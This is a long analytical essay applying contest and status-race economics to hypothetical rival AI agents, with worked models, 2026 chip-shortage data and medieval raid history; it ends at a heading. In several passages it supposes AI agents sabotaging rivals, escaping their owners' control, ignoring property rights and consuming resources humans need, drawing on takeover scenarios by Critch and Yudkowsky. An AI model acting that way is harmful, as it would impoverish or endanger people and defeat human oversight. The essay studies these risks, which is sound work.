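*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) models consumption as a game in which each person divides an income between a status good and other consumption. Status is the person's rank in consumption of the status good. As in an auction, the best amount to spend depends on what others spend. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their own spending alone, everyone spends more on the status good than is efficient. Richer people still outspend poorer ones, so the extra spending changes nobody's rank.

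If the society becomes richer, almost everyone spends more on the status good, and utility falls at each income level. A person with the same income has more people above them in the richer society than in the poorer one. Someone whose own income grows along with everyone else's may still be better off. In an earlier version, Hopkins and Kornienko (2002) also found that people in a richer society spend a higher proportion of their income on the status good.

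The Statistics Norway paper on Hirsch found no reason in advance to expect richer societies to seek status more. This is compatible with Hopkins and Kornienko's model, in which growth can intensify a status race. Their model assumes a particular form of concern for status, and other preferences could give a different result.

*Cardinal Sins* (Hopkins, 2021) explained that when people care only about rank, each person's spending depends only on the incomes from the poorest person's up to their own, so a change at the very top does not affect anyone lower down. This conflicts with Frank's cascade and with several empirical studies in which the spending of the rich affected that of other people.

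Hopkins therefore considers people who care about the size of the gap between themselves and others. People with what he calls "rivalrous" preferences dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead. They spend more when anyone else spends more, whether that person is richer or poorer. So higher incomes at the top can make the middle classes spend more and leave them worse off, even though their own incomes have not changed.

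An artificial agent that wants only to be first can likewise stop once its nearest rival can no longer catch up, but one that wants the largest possible lead has no such stopping point. The self-play reward described earlier depends on the size of the lead.

### The cost of a simple contest

How much of the prize's value do the rivals use up? Economists often study this with a model called a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose that $n$ equal rivals compete for a prize that each values at $V$, such as recognition as the best among them. Rival $i$ spends $x_i$ and cannot recover it, win or lose. Its chance of winning is its share of total spending, $S$. Its expected payoff is therefore

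$$\frac{x_i}{S}V - x_i.$$

Spending a little more raises the rival's chance of winning at a rate of $(S - x_i)/S^2$ per unit. The rival stops when that extra chance is worth exactly what it costs:

$$\frac{S - x_i}{S^2}V = 1.$$

Equal rivals all spend the same amount $x$, so $S = nx$. Substituting this gives

$$x = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}, \qquad S = \frac{(n-1)V}{n}.$$

Each rival's chance of winning is $x/S = 1/n$, which is what it would have been if each had spent a single unit.

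| Rivals | Value of the prize | Each spends | Total spending | Each rival's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,400 | 600 | 1,200 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 216 | 2,160 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 9,600 | 2,400 | 4,800 | 1 in 2 |

Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten together spend 90 percent of it. Each of the ten spends much less than each of the two, but the total affects bystanders, and it is nearly twice as large. If the prize becomes four times as valuable, two rivals spend four times as much, and their chances of winning stay the same.

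Both rivals can see this and still be unable to stop. In the first row of the table, each expects to gain 1,200 − 600 = 600. If both cut their spending to 300, each would expect to gain 900. But if only one cuts, its chance of winning drops to a third and its expected gain falls to 500. Once both have cut, either one can increase its expected gain from 900 to about 1,003 by raising its spending to 549.

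The formula also limits the race, because rivals who calculate correctly spend less in total than $V$, the value of first place to one of them. This is reassuring only if $V$ is not very high, and a very wealthy agent might value first place at more than a city's yearly electricity bill. Cheaper equipment would not necessarily help. If $V$ stays the same in dollars and the price of chips halves, the rivals buy twice as many chips.

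Agents could also spend more than the formula predicts. People in laboratory contests usually do, but it is unclear whether AI agents would. The formula also assumes that the bigger spender sometimes loses by luck. If the agents could measure each other's clusters exactly and the largest always won, two equal rivals would together spend, on average, the full value of the prize.

AI developers already compete in a similar way. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model companies that invest to raise their win rate against one another's models. If the companies are identical, there is an equilibrium in which all invest the same amount and produce equally capable models, so none gains an advantage. Using data from LM Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models, and from OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many developers,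 Raman and colleagues find that the frontier has become more crowded over time. The companies still have different strengths. Spending that leaves ranks level is not always wasted, because it also produces better models for people to use.

### When the race weakens

Two rivals may not care equally about winning. If they value first place at $V_1$ and $V_2$, the same reasoning gives

$$S = \frac{V_1V_2}{V_1+V_2}.$$

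When both rivals value first place at 2,400, total spending is 1,200, as in the table. If the second rival values it at only 240, the total falls to about 218, even though the first still values it at 2,400. The first spends about 198 and the second about 20, and the first wins ten times out of eleven. The second has little reason to compete, so the first can win without spending much.

A gap in ability has a similar effect. Suppose both rivals value first place at 2,400, but one achieves ten times as much with each unit it spends. Each then spends about 198, for a total of about 397, roughly a third of what two equally able rivals would spend together.

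Rivals who care only a little about rank may not compete at all. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the general solution for any number of rivals to predict how much effort online workers will put into competitions. That solution implies that a contestant stays out if the prize is worth less to it than the total the others spend. If two agents each value first place at 2,400, a third will join only if first place is worth more than 1,200 to it. A thousand agents with a mild interest in rank might therefore add no spending to a race between two agents that care intensely.

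By this reasoning, rivals spend the most when they are closely matched and care a great deal about rank. Copies of one AI system would be as closely matched as rivals can be, if they regarded one another as rivals at all. An agent far ahead of the rest would have much less reason to spend on rank.

### Why rivals also pull each other down

In the contest above, a rival's chance of winning is $x_i/S$, and it can raise that chance through sabotage, by making others' spending less effective. Sabotage would gain nothing for an agent that cared only about how much it had, but an agent that cares about relative position benefits from a rival's loss as well as from its own gain. It will choose sabotage if that takes fewer resources.

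Sabotage is common in human contests. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) describes how John H. Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company, sent out salesmen in the 1890s who did not have to sell anything. They followed rival salesmen from shop to shop and persuaded customers to cancel their orders. Saboteurs usually target the strongest contestant, because holding back a weaker one does not help if the strongest still wins.

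People will pay to harm others even when the only reward is rank. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013), French students did a tedious decoding task in groups of three for ten rounds. Everyone received the same wage, worth one euro a round, however well they did. Participants solved about 23 items a round without any ranking and about 29 when they could see how they ranked. In another version, they could also spend part of their wage to lower the scores of others in their group. The average score was then about 25, so sabotage cancelled most of the improvement.

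About 35 percent of participants paid for sabotage at least once. This rose to 51 percent when the screen showed a gold medal for the winner and a donkey's hat for the person who came last. Participants mostly targeted the person ranked just above them or someone with whom they were tied, which suggests they wanted rank rather than simply to cause harm. But some of the sabotage was revenge. Participants bought more of it after someone had sabotaged them, even though the groups changed every round and they didn't know who was responsible. Only 7 to 14 percent of participants bought sabotage in any given round.

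Language models have shown something similar in what they write. When Ma and colleagues had competing models judge one another's answers, they saw signs of strategic voting and looked for deliberately negative reviews of opponents. Overall, though, the votes depended mainly on the quality of the answers. Increasing the number of debaters from four to ten did not significantly change the intensity of the competition, whereas in the contest model it would cut each rival's spending roughly in half. The comparison is weak because a language model uses almost no resources when it boasts.

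Sabotage can increase or reduce the total resources used in a race. Rivals use resources on attacks and on defences against them. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2005 report that American firms spent 8 to 24 percent of their computing budgets on data security. But people put in less effort when they expect someone to undo it. If that effort was wasteful anyway, as when rivals compete to build the most impressive tower and the towers have no use, discouraging it saves resources. Whether this saves more than attack and defence use up depends on the case.

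### Private gains and market losses among AI agents

In the contest model, one rival's gain can come with a loss for the group. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects among AI agents in a simulated market. Eight language models each ran a company for 500 simulated days, starting with $500,000 in cash. They set prices, ordered stock, and paid for marketing and research, and could revise their plans every seven days.

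To measure one agent's effect, Yan and colleagues replaced that agent with a fixed set of business rules for running its company and ran the market again. The seven other agents stayed and could adapt. The difference between the two runs gave the agent's private gain and its effect on its competitors, which added up to its effect on the market's total return. The table gives the averages over three simulated economies for the four agents that did better than the fixed rules.

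| Agent | Private gain | Effect on the seven competitors | Effect on the market's total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$131,550 | −$221,220 | −$89,660 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,360 | +$350,330 | +$466,680 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$23,280 | +$133,640 | +$156,920 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +$13,620 | −$97,820 | −$84,200 |

Sol gained the most for itself but reduced the market's total profit, while Astra gained almost as much and raised it. The records suggest that the difference came from their effects on competitors. Sol spent more than Astra on marketing and capacity and took more orders, and its competitors lost more revenue than they saved by cutting back. With Astra in the market, competitors saved more than they lost in revenue. The market as a whole still lost money in all three economies, so Astra only made the total loss smaller.

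The results varied considerably around these averages. Sol's effect on the market was negative in two of the three economies and positive in the third. Yan and colleagues identified fairly stable effects in only four of the 56 pairings of one agent with another, and they offer their explanations as hypotheses. The agents were also pursuing profit, so the experiment shows how competition among AI agents can affect the competitors, but not that any of them wanted rank.

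The simulation also does not show what happens to outsiders. The returns are those of the eight companies, and Yan and colleagues state that these figures exclude consumer welfare and wider social costs. If a rival forces a company to cut its prices, the company may lose money while its customers gain, so a fall in the market's total return could accompany either a benefit or a harm to everyone else. The simulation has no labour market and no scarcity among shared suppliers, so its agents could not drive up the price of anything that people outside the contest needed to buy.

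## How the spending reaches humans through prices and shared resources

Two agents racing to build the larger computing cluster need electricity, land and memory chips. Households also buy all three, the chips mostly inside phones and laptops. When the agents use more electricity, the grid has to run costlier power stations, and in many markets the costliest station running sets the price for everyone. This raises the electricity bills of households that have no part in the race. How much prices rise depends mainly on how easily supply can grow, and whether a household ends up worse off depends on what it owns. Some things a race would use up, such as the planet's capacity to shed heat, have no price.

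### A worked example

Suppose that sellers of electricity supply $Q$ units at a price of $P = Q$, because each unit costs a little more to produce than the last. Humans buy $100 - P$ units. Without a race, the price settles at 50 and humans buy 50 units. They would have paid between 50 and 100 for each of these units. The difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay is their consumer surplus, a triangle with an area of $\tfrac12 \times 50 \times 50 = 1250$.

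Now let the rivals spend a total of $R$ on electricity, which buys them $R/P$ units. Total purchases have to equal supply:

$$(100 - P) + \frac{R}{P} = P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = 25 + \sqrt{625 + \frac{R}{2}}.$$

In the contest described earlier, two rivals spent 1,200 between them, or 4,800 when the prize was worth four times as much. The table shows what happens if they spend it all on electricity. The last column gives the surplus of whoever owns the supply, which is what they receive beyond the cost of production.

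| Rivals spend | Price | Humans buy | Rivals buy | Human buyers' surplus | Owners' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 1,200 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 800 | 1,800 |
| 4,800 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 3,200 |

Human buyers lose 36 percent of their surplus in the smaller race and 84 percent in the larger one. Half of the rivals' electricity comes from new production, and people would have bought the other half at the old price.

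These results depend heavily on the supply curve. If sellers could produce any amount at a cost of 50, the price would not move and human buyers would lose nothing. If supply were fixed at 50 units, as it roughly is for land, the smaller race would push the price to about 68 and cut human buyers' surplus to about 520. The larger race would push the price to almost 99, and humans would buy only slightly more than one of the 50 units.

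The example also assumes that the rivals spend a fixed sum. An agent ranked by how many machines it runs, rather than by what it paid for them, might spend more when the price rises.

### Who owns the inputs

If humans own the whole supply, they collect the owners' surplus as well as the buyers' surplus. Their total rises from 2,500 without a race to 2,600 in the smaller race and 3,400 in the larger one, because the rivals pay humans more for electricity than the human buyers lose. If AI agents own the supply, humans get only the buyers' surplus, which falls from 1,250 to 800 and then to 200.

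Most real cases would lie somewhere between. If humans own a share $s$ of the supply, the smaller race leaves them better off when

$$800 + 1800s > 1250 + 1250s,$$

which requires them to own about 82 percent. In the larger race, 54 percent is enough, because the owners' gains grow faster than the buyers' losses.

A single household can do much worse than the group. A household that would pay up to 70 for its one unit of electricity has a surplus of 20 without the race and 10 in the smaller race, and it stops buying in the larger race. If it owns a fiftieth of the supply, it also receives 25, 36 or 64 respectively, so either race leaves it better off overall, although in the larger race it has money and no electricity. A tenant who values electricity the same but owns no shares receives none of this income, so either race leaves the tenant worse off.

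The money helps only if the household can spend it on something it wants. If the rivals are also bidding for land and food-processing plants, the owner of a power station may earn more but be able to buy less. An AI rival that expects a shortage may also buy the power station outright and collect the gains from every later price rise. All this assumes that the agents pay for what they want. Agents strong enough to ignore property rights could take the electricity, and humans would lose both surpluses.

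### When a price rise counts as a harm

In the smaller race, human buyers lose 450 and owners gain 550, with the rivals paying the extra 100. As with the village roofer's doubled rate, most of what buyers lose becomes someone else's income.

If the rivals end up ranked as they began, the real waste is the 20 units of electricity they used. Ten of those units were additional production, which cost 550, and humans gave up the other ten, which were worth 550 to them. The total loss is therefore 1,100, which equals the rivals' spending of 1,200 minus the 100 that humans gain when they own the supply. In that case, the rivals bear the whole loss.

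But offsetting buyers' losses against sellers' gains assumes that a dollar matters as much to the person who loses it as to the person who receives it. In a textbook model with complete markets, people can insure against any event, so the household could have bought cover against a jump in power prices from someone who would profit from the jump. Few real households can do that. When such markets are missing, or when people cannot borrow to get through a bad year, economists do count price effects as a source of inefficiency. For example, a solvent bakery that is worth keeping can go out of business after a price change because no bank will lend to it.

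Fairness is a separate reason to count the loss. When city-dwellers buy second homes in a village, existing homeowners gain, but young people who grew up there can't afford to stay. If a dollar lost by the electricity buyers counts at least 1.23 times as much as a dollar gained by the owners, the smaller race harms humans overall even when humans own everything.

Consumer surplus also measures what people can pay. A poor family may need its last unit of heating far more than a rich family needs a heated pool, yet the rich family will usually bid more for the energy.

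### The memory shortage of 2026

The 2026 memory chip shortage shows what happens when a few rich buyers suddenly want an input that ordinary people also need. *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (The Straits Times, 2026) names Meta, Google and Microsoft among the firms whose AI data centres have taken up much of the supply. The buyers are companies, not AIs in a status race, so the shortage is evidence only about the effects of this kind of demand.

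Chipmakers shifted production towards the memory used for AI, which left less of the conventional kind for phones and PCs (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix eye $139 billion combined Q3 profit*, 2026). AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take about half of the available capacity, according to the market research firm IDC, whose December forecast is covered in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Gangwar, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, average prices rose 47 percent for DRAM, a device's working memory, and 63 percent for NAND, its storage.

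IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise 28.7 percent in 2026, to $586, and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682, according to *IDC: Average smartphone price to hit $682 in 2027* (Mediasat, 2026). It also expects shipments to fall from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 953 million in 2027. Phones priced under $200 are declining fastest, from 533 million shipped in 2025 to an expected 180 million or so in 2027.

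The average price is a somewhat misleading measure of what buyers lose. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) attributes to IDC's Nabila Popal the point that when cheap models disappear, the average rises even if no remaining phone costs more. But some manufacturers have kept the price the same and cut the memory, a loss the average does not reflect. Poorer regions seem to be losing most. IDC expects 2027 shipments to fall 20.1 percent in the Middle East and Africa, compared with 3 percent in the United States, where carriers help buyers pay in instalments and more people buy expensive phones.

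These are all forecasts, and IDC has revised its own. In February it expected phone prices to rise 14 percent in 2026. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) raised that forecast to 27.6 percent. Counterpoint, another research firm, forecasts a 6 percent drop in shipments for 2027, about half the drop IDC expects.

As in the example, the owners of the supply have gained a great deal. The Korean chipmaker SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won (about $62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 632 percent from a year earlier. It plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), and will spend a further 10 trillion won on shares for its employees. Humans own SK hynix, so a good part of what phone buyers lose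 goes to other humans, but a phone buyer in Nairobi who owns no shares gets none of it.

High prices should eventually bring more supply, but building chip factories takes years. New capacity is due in 2028, but IDC expects AI and servers to get it first and expects no relief for phones before the second half of that year. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. People could therefore suffer for years from a race even though its inputs are quite easy to make in the long run.

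The data centres behind the present shortage run services that people use, so a buyer who pays more for a phone may also get a better assistant on it. Clusters that two agents built to impress each other would raise phone prices just as much, but might give phone buyers nothing in return.

### Resources without a price

When rivals buy electricity, they pay the seller, and the higher price gives everyone a reason to use less. Their computers turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, which spreads into air and water that no one owns. No one is paid for this heat, and no price on it discourages the rivals from producing it.

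At present this heat has almost no effect on global temperature. Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and humans use a little under 20 terawatts of energy. But if rival clusters added heat equal to 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight, or 1,200 terawatts, Earth would warm by roughly 0.7°C, before counting feedbacks such as melting ice. This is because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 1 percent more power raises the temperature by about a quarter of a percent. Humanity's energy use would have to double about six times to reach that level. Ground-based solar power would add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but it would need a great deal of land. With either power source, the heat from each rival's cluster would affect everyone on Earth, while only that rival would gain rank from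 it.

Rivals can also use up an unowned resource because whoever arrives first gets it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked this out for interstellar colonists. In the model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and send out more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis. Suppose a colony can afford to launch $N$ seeds, and colonists have to launch $A$ seeds for one to survive the trip. If the trip covers a distance $x$ and each generation takes a time $T$, the colonists at the front are those who achieve the greatest speed,

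$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{N}{A} \ge 1.$$

If $N/A$ were above 1, colonists could give up some surplus seeds to travel faster, and those who did would pull ahead. So $N/A$ equals 1 at the front, and on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony. Each colony uses everything else it produces to keep up, much as rivals in some contests spend the full value of the prize.

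Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. An inhabited planet in its path could even survive, isolated in a quiet region, if its resources took too long to exploit. The model is about colonists under selection for speed and does not include AIs or a desire for rank. It also assumes that the frontier has moved far from its origin, whereas any near-term AI race would start on Earth. Still, it implies that a bystander's resources are at greater risk the faster a rival could turn them into further growth.

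Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a similar process, the "production web". Companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they can run without any human input. For a long time people benefit, because the companies sell them goods at very low prices. The low prices also make it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, since competition law mainly protects consumers from paying too much. Eventually the companies no longer need to please humans, and they use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

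Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces managers before engineers, and in another, it replaces engineers first. In a third, banks automate too, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. All the versions end the same way because competition pushes in the same direction regardless of which company or program takes each step. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and thinks that correcting one system or shutting down one company might not stop it.

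The story doesn't explain how the owners lose control. A fully automated company could trade in the web as efficiently as its competitors and still pay its profits to human shareholders, who could spend them on clean water. The competition becomes a catastrophe only if the companies escape their owners' control, or if the damage builds up without being priced and no government can stop it. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (x-risk is short for existential risk) adds that no known case of such competition has ended so badly, and that AI might also make it milder. For instance, better information about who is ahead can discourage racing, as happened in the contest model when one rival was clearly stronger.

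The companies in Critch's story compete over production, and to stay in business they must at first make things that people want to buy. Agents competing only for each other's regard would have no such reason to serve humans, even at the beginning.

### Humans and machines competing for a fixed supply

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and machines as the same kind of economic entity. Both use resources to maintain themselves and supply labour. Each group grows when its members get more than they need for upkeep and shrinks when they get less. Electricity serves the same economic function for machines as food does for people, according to *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an account of Korinek's work from the Darden School of Business.

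Both kinds of labour need something in fixed supply, $T$, such as land or energy. In the simplest version, machines can do any human job, and total output is

$$Y = T^{\alpha}(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^{1-\alpha},$$

where $L_h$ and $L_m$ are the numbers of humans and machines, and $A_h$ and $A_m$ are their productivities. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on the fixed supply.

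Machines increase the number of humans this economy can support once a machine produces more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as much as a human for each unit of upkeep. If $\alpha$ is one third, the threshold is 1.5 times as much. Above it, machines produce more than they use, and humans can live on the difference, but only if they own $T$. Korinek remarks that one could describe this outcome either as humans owning the machines or as the machines being free but having no money. At the opposite extreme, the machines own $T$ and produce only for themselves. That economy still works, so humans can't count on being needed as customers.

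Korinek then lets machine productivity keep growing. The number of humans and the value of an extra human worker both fall towards zero, except in three cases:

1. Humans keep all the income beyond what the machines need for upkeep.
2. The machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human consumption.
3. Human labour remains essential to something that the machines themselves need.

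If the machines wanted rank, that could change which of these exceptions holds. A machine that only wanted to compute might have no use for farmland, so people could keep farming under the second exception. But if owning more land than its rival raised its rank, it would value the land, and the exception would no longer apply. The desire for rank could still help humans through the third exception if the machines came to value things that only humans can make.

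The model assumes, as Thomas Malthus did in 1798, that population grows when people have more to live on. This fits people badly, since birth rates have fallen in most rich countries. But a shrinking population would not help if people owned none of $T$ and their work paid less than the cost of food. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) attributes the danger to the scarcity of things that nobody can reproduce. Competition with machines is therefore most dangerous for people who have only their labour to sell.

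### Would abundance leave enough for humans?

One objection is that advanced AI would have so many resources that it could easily leave Earth alone. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches Earth, and the solar system is full of rock and metal. Agents with access to all that would seem to have little reason to fight humans for farmland.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that how rich someone is does not tell you what they will spend money on. He imagines superintelligences surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045 percent of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault could afford to send you $77, but he won't unless he has a reason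 to. Similarly, a superintelligence would leave sunlight for Earth only if it cared about something that lives there.

The real cost would depend on where the collectors were. Because the Sun is a disc and not a point, a shell of collectors at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 30,000 times larger to give Earth full daylight. That would raise the cost from $77 to about $2.3 million, still a very small part of $170 billion.

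Yudkowsky argues that the law of comparative advantage does not guarantee that humans could pay for the sunlight. Under this law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently, but the law assumes that both go on existing. What people can make with their land and sunlight may be worth less to a superintelligence than the land and sunlight themselves. After the car arrived, horses could still work, but their labour was not always worth the cost of their hay.

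Readers of the essay raised several objections. One was that Arnault does give to charity, around $100 million by one reader's estimate, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another was that humans would be asking only to keep what they already have, which seems easier to grant than a gift. A third reader cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that superintelligences might care about humans slightly, which might be enough if keeping people alive takes almost none of their resources.

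The best answer to the third objection came from another reader, who distinguished caring a little from caring enough. If an AI would pay one dollar for your survival, that may be enough while air, food and warmth are freely available on Earth. Once other agents are taking the planet apart for materials, these things have to be produced at great expense, and leaving your part of the planet alone becomes expensive too. A status race would raise the price of keeping humans alive in the same way, because every agent would be bidding up the resources that humans live on.

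A race would also explain why an AI would want all the sunlight and not just a comfortable amount, a question Yudkowsky has to deal with separately. No fixed amount is enough for an agent that wants more than its rival. But competing for rank gives them no particular reason to take Earth's share, because neither falls behind if both leave the same gap for Earth. Rivals would be tempted to take it if they were so evenly matched that one part in two billion could decide who was first, or if each suspected the other of filling the gap. An enforceable agreement to reserve that share for humans would require them to give up very little.

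So abundance helps humans only if the agents care about them to some degree or humans have some enforceable claim. It reduces what agents give up by sparing humans, but it doesn't give them a reason to do so.

### When cheap goods stop showing rank

Abundance might instead end the race. If any agent can have a huge cluster for almost nothing, owning one no longer shows that an agent outranks others, so rivals who want to impress each other would have to compete over something else.

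People kept competing over clothes after machines made them cheap, and hand-made clothes became the luxury version. By this reasoning, even if machines could make everything at no cost, people would still pay for human work, because human time would stay scarce and so could still show rank. This is a fairly hopeful argument about jobs, but only if those seeking status are human.

Artificial rivals might choose other scarce things. The slides of *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024) list what would remain impossible to reproduce in an economy with human-level AI: land and physical space, energy and raw materials, and original art and historical artefacts. Laws would keep intellectual property scarce. Computers and robots would still cost something, but factories could always make more.

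The effect on humans would depend greatly on what the agents compete over. If two agents compete to own the most Van Gogh paintings, the price of a Van Gogh soars and museums suffer, but almost everyone else can ignore it. If they compete over land, they bid for a fixed supply that people need for food, and the worked example showed how quickly that can price people out. Abundance would push rivals away from goods that factories can multiply and towards goods in fixed supply. This protects humans only if the rivals settle on something humans can do without.

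### Moving the race into space

Rivals might also move the competition into space. Machines don't need air, and in space they would have far more sunlight and could radiate their heat away without warming Earth. If rank depended on total computing power, the location of the computers wouldn't matter, and Earth would soon hold only a small share of them. In the price example, the supply curve would flatten, and even enormous spending would barely raise the price of what humans buy.

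But the rivals would begin on Earth, and because a race rewards speed, they would have reason to build their first thousand rockets with the power stations, factories and mines that already exist. Hanson finds that under some plausible conditions colonists would not launch seeds until growth at home had slowed. Applied to AI rivals, this suggests that they might exploit Earth heavily before leaving it. They could also keep their holdings on Earth after expanding into space, because an agent that counts everything it owns can count a wheat field as well as a moon. And if their solar collectors orbit between Earth and the Sun, moving the race into space could darken the planet.

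It is also uncertain how wasteful a race beyond the solar system would be. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, in which settlers make short hops over many generations, with a design in which they travel very far in one step. The long trips would use limited resources and involve few generations, so competition would have less opportunity to select for settlers who burn everything to go faster. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate before the expansion begins.

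Earth's gravity may give humans some protection later on. Lifting rock off Earth takes far more energy than lifting it off an asteroid, so rivals that already had factories in space would probably mine the asteroids first. In that case, the greatest danger to humans would come early, while the rivals still depended on the same grids, ports and chip factories as everyone else.

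## How fights over standing harm people who are not fighting

Rivals also harm outsiders by attacking one another. A great lord in medieval France lived on rents and taxes from peasants and townspeople, and in return he was supposed to protect them. An enemy who burned his villages reduced his income and showed everyone that he had failed to protect his people. The villagers lost their homes and food, and often their lives.

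The contest model treated sabotage as a way to rise by lowering a rival. Here the sabotage passes through other people's property. Let $L$ be what the lord's loss of income and honour is worth to a raider, $c$ what the raid costs him, and $s$ whatever he himself loses because the villagers suffer, such as taxes he hoped to collect from them later. The raid pays when

$$L > c + s.$$

The villagers' losses affect the raider's decision only if they affect $s$. Suppose a village is worth 200 to its inhabitants, burning it costs the raider 4, and he values the lord's loss at 10. If $s$ is zero, he gains 6 by burning the village, while the villagers lose 200. If he expects to rule the village himself, $s$ may exceed 6, and then he does better to leave it alone.

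### The Black Prince's raid of 1355

Edward of Woodstock, later known as the Black Prince, led a raid of this kind across southern France in the autumn of 1355. His father, Edward III of England, had been at war with the French crown since 1337. The quarrel began over Gascony, the territory around Bordeaux that English kings held as vassals of the king of France.

The Prince left Bordeaux on 5 October with 5,000 to 6,000 English and Gascon soldiers and about 15,000 horses. A week later he reached the county of Armagnac, whose count, John, represented the French king in the region. The army split into three columns that marched side by side to burn more. It took eleven days to cross the county, and only two towns within its reach escaped.

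John of Armagnac waited in Toulouse for a siege. The Prince instead forded two rivers that the French had thought impassable, passed within a few miles of the city and continued east through the richest grain country in the south. His men burned windmills so that the region could not grind grain to feed an army. At Carcassonne the townspeople withdrew to the citadel and offered a huge sum if the English would spare the town below. The Prince refused the money and burned the town. On 8 November he reached Narbonne, which was almost as populous as London, and his men sacked it too.

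The army then turned back. On 15 November it razed four large towns while its leaders were at a nearby monastery, becoming lay brothers of the Dominican order. It crossed into Gascony on 28 November and reached La Réole on 2 December, having marched 675 miles. It had destroyed about 500 villages, more than ten a day in enemy territory, and lost very few men.

The English also captured the region's tax records and learned from them how much revenue they were destroying. Carcassonne alone had paid more tax than seven provinces combined. The four main towns that the army burned had paid the wages of 1,000 men-at-arms and a further 100,000 écus a year, which by one estimate was about 2 percent of the French crown's income. The ruined towns had paid an estimated 400,000 écus a year in all in war taxes. The historian Clifford Rogers concluded that the importance of this economic damage "can hardly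 be exaggerated". These figures cover the king's losses and leave out the houses, animals and lives that the inhabitants lost. Towns across the south spent heavily on their walls for several years afterwards.

Standing was only one of the Prince's motives. John of Armagnac had spent that summer raiding Gascony and burning the suburbs of its towns, so the Gascon lords wanted revenge. The Prince wanted to secure Gascony and deprive the French king of money. But he also reported that his Gascon lords were "much comforted" as he laid waste to Armagnac, and contemporaries counted the blow to French prestige among the raid's successes. Depriving the king of money was reason enough for the raid, so it can't show that a wish for rank alone would make people burn villages. Still, when a rival's wealth and honour both depend on the same villages, an attacker who wants to reduce either one has a reason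 to burn them.

A lord could protect his own lands by helping an attacking army. Gaston, Count of Foix, who hated John of Armagnac, met the Prince on 17 November and gave him provisions, guides and free passage. The Prince's army then burned many towns that did not belong to Gaston. A village's survival could depend on its lord's alliances, in which the villagers had no say.

### The Jacquerie of 1358

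In September 1356 the Black Prince defeated the main French army at Poitiers and captured King John II. The lull in the fighting brought villagers little relief. Thousands of soldiers from both sides had lost their wages, and many formed bands that lived by looting and ransom. The nobles had lost the battle and were failing to protect the countryside, yet a new law required peasants to help defend the nobles' castles.

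On 28 May 1358, peasants at Saint-Leu, north of Paris, rose against the nobility. The revolt became known as the Jacquerie, after "Jacques", the nobles' nickname for a peasant. The rebels complained that the nobles had "shamed and despoiled the realm". The chronicler Jean Froissart, an aristocrat with no sympathy for the rebels, wrote that they destroyed more than 150 noble houses and castles and murdered the families inside. The amnesty that the king's son issued as regent that August omits the atrocities in Froissart's account and criticises the nobles as severely as the peasants.

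Nobles who had been enemies joined forces against the revolt. Charles II of Navarre, who was trying to take the throne from the regent's family, led the army that destroyed the main peasant force at Mello on 10 June. A day earlier at Meaux, Gaston of Foix and Jean de Grailly, a Gascon lord who had fought for the English at Poitiers, had rescued nobles besieged in the fortress. The nobles then plundered the town and set it on fire, and it burned for two weeks. They then burned cottages and killed peasants in the surrounding country. Reprisals continued through August, and the fines on rebel districts were so heavy that many people fled.

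The war exposed peasants to attack from both sides, and when they revolted against the nobility, rivals who had been fighting each other joined forces to put them down. The war was not the revolt's only cause, since some historians trace it to strains that went back as far as the famine of 1315.

### What chivalry protected

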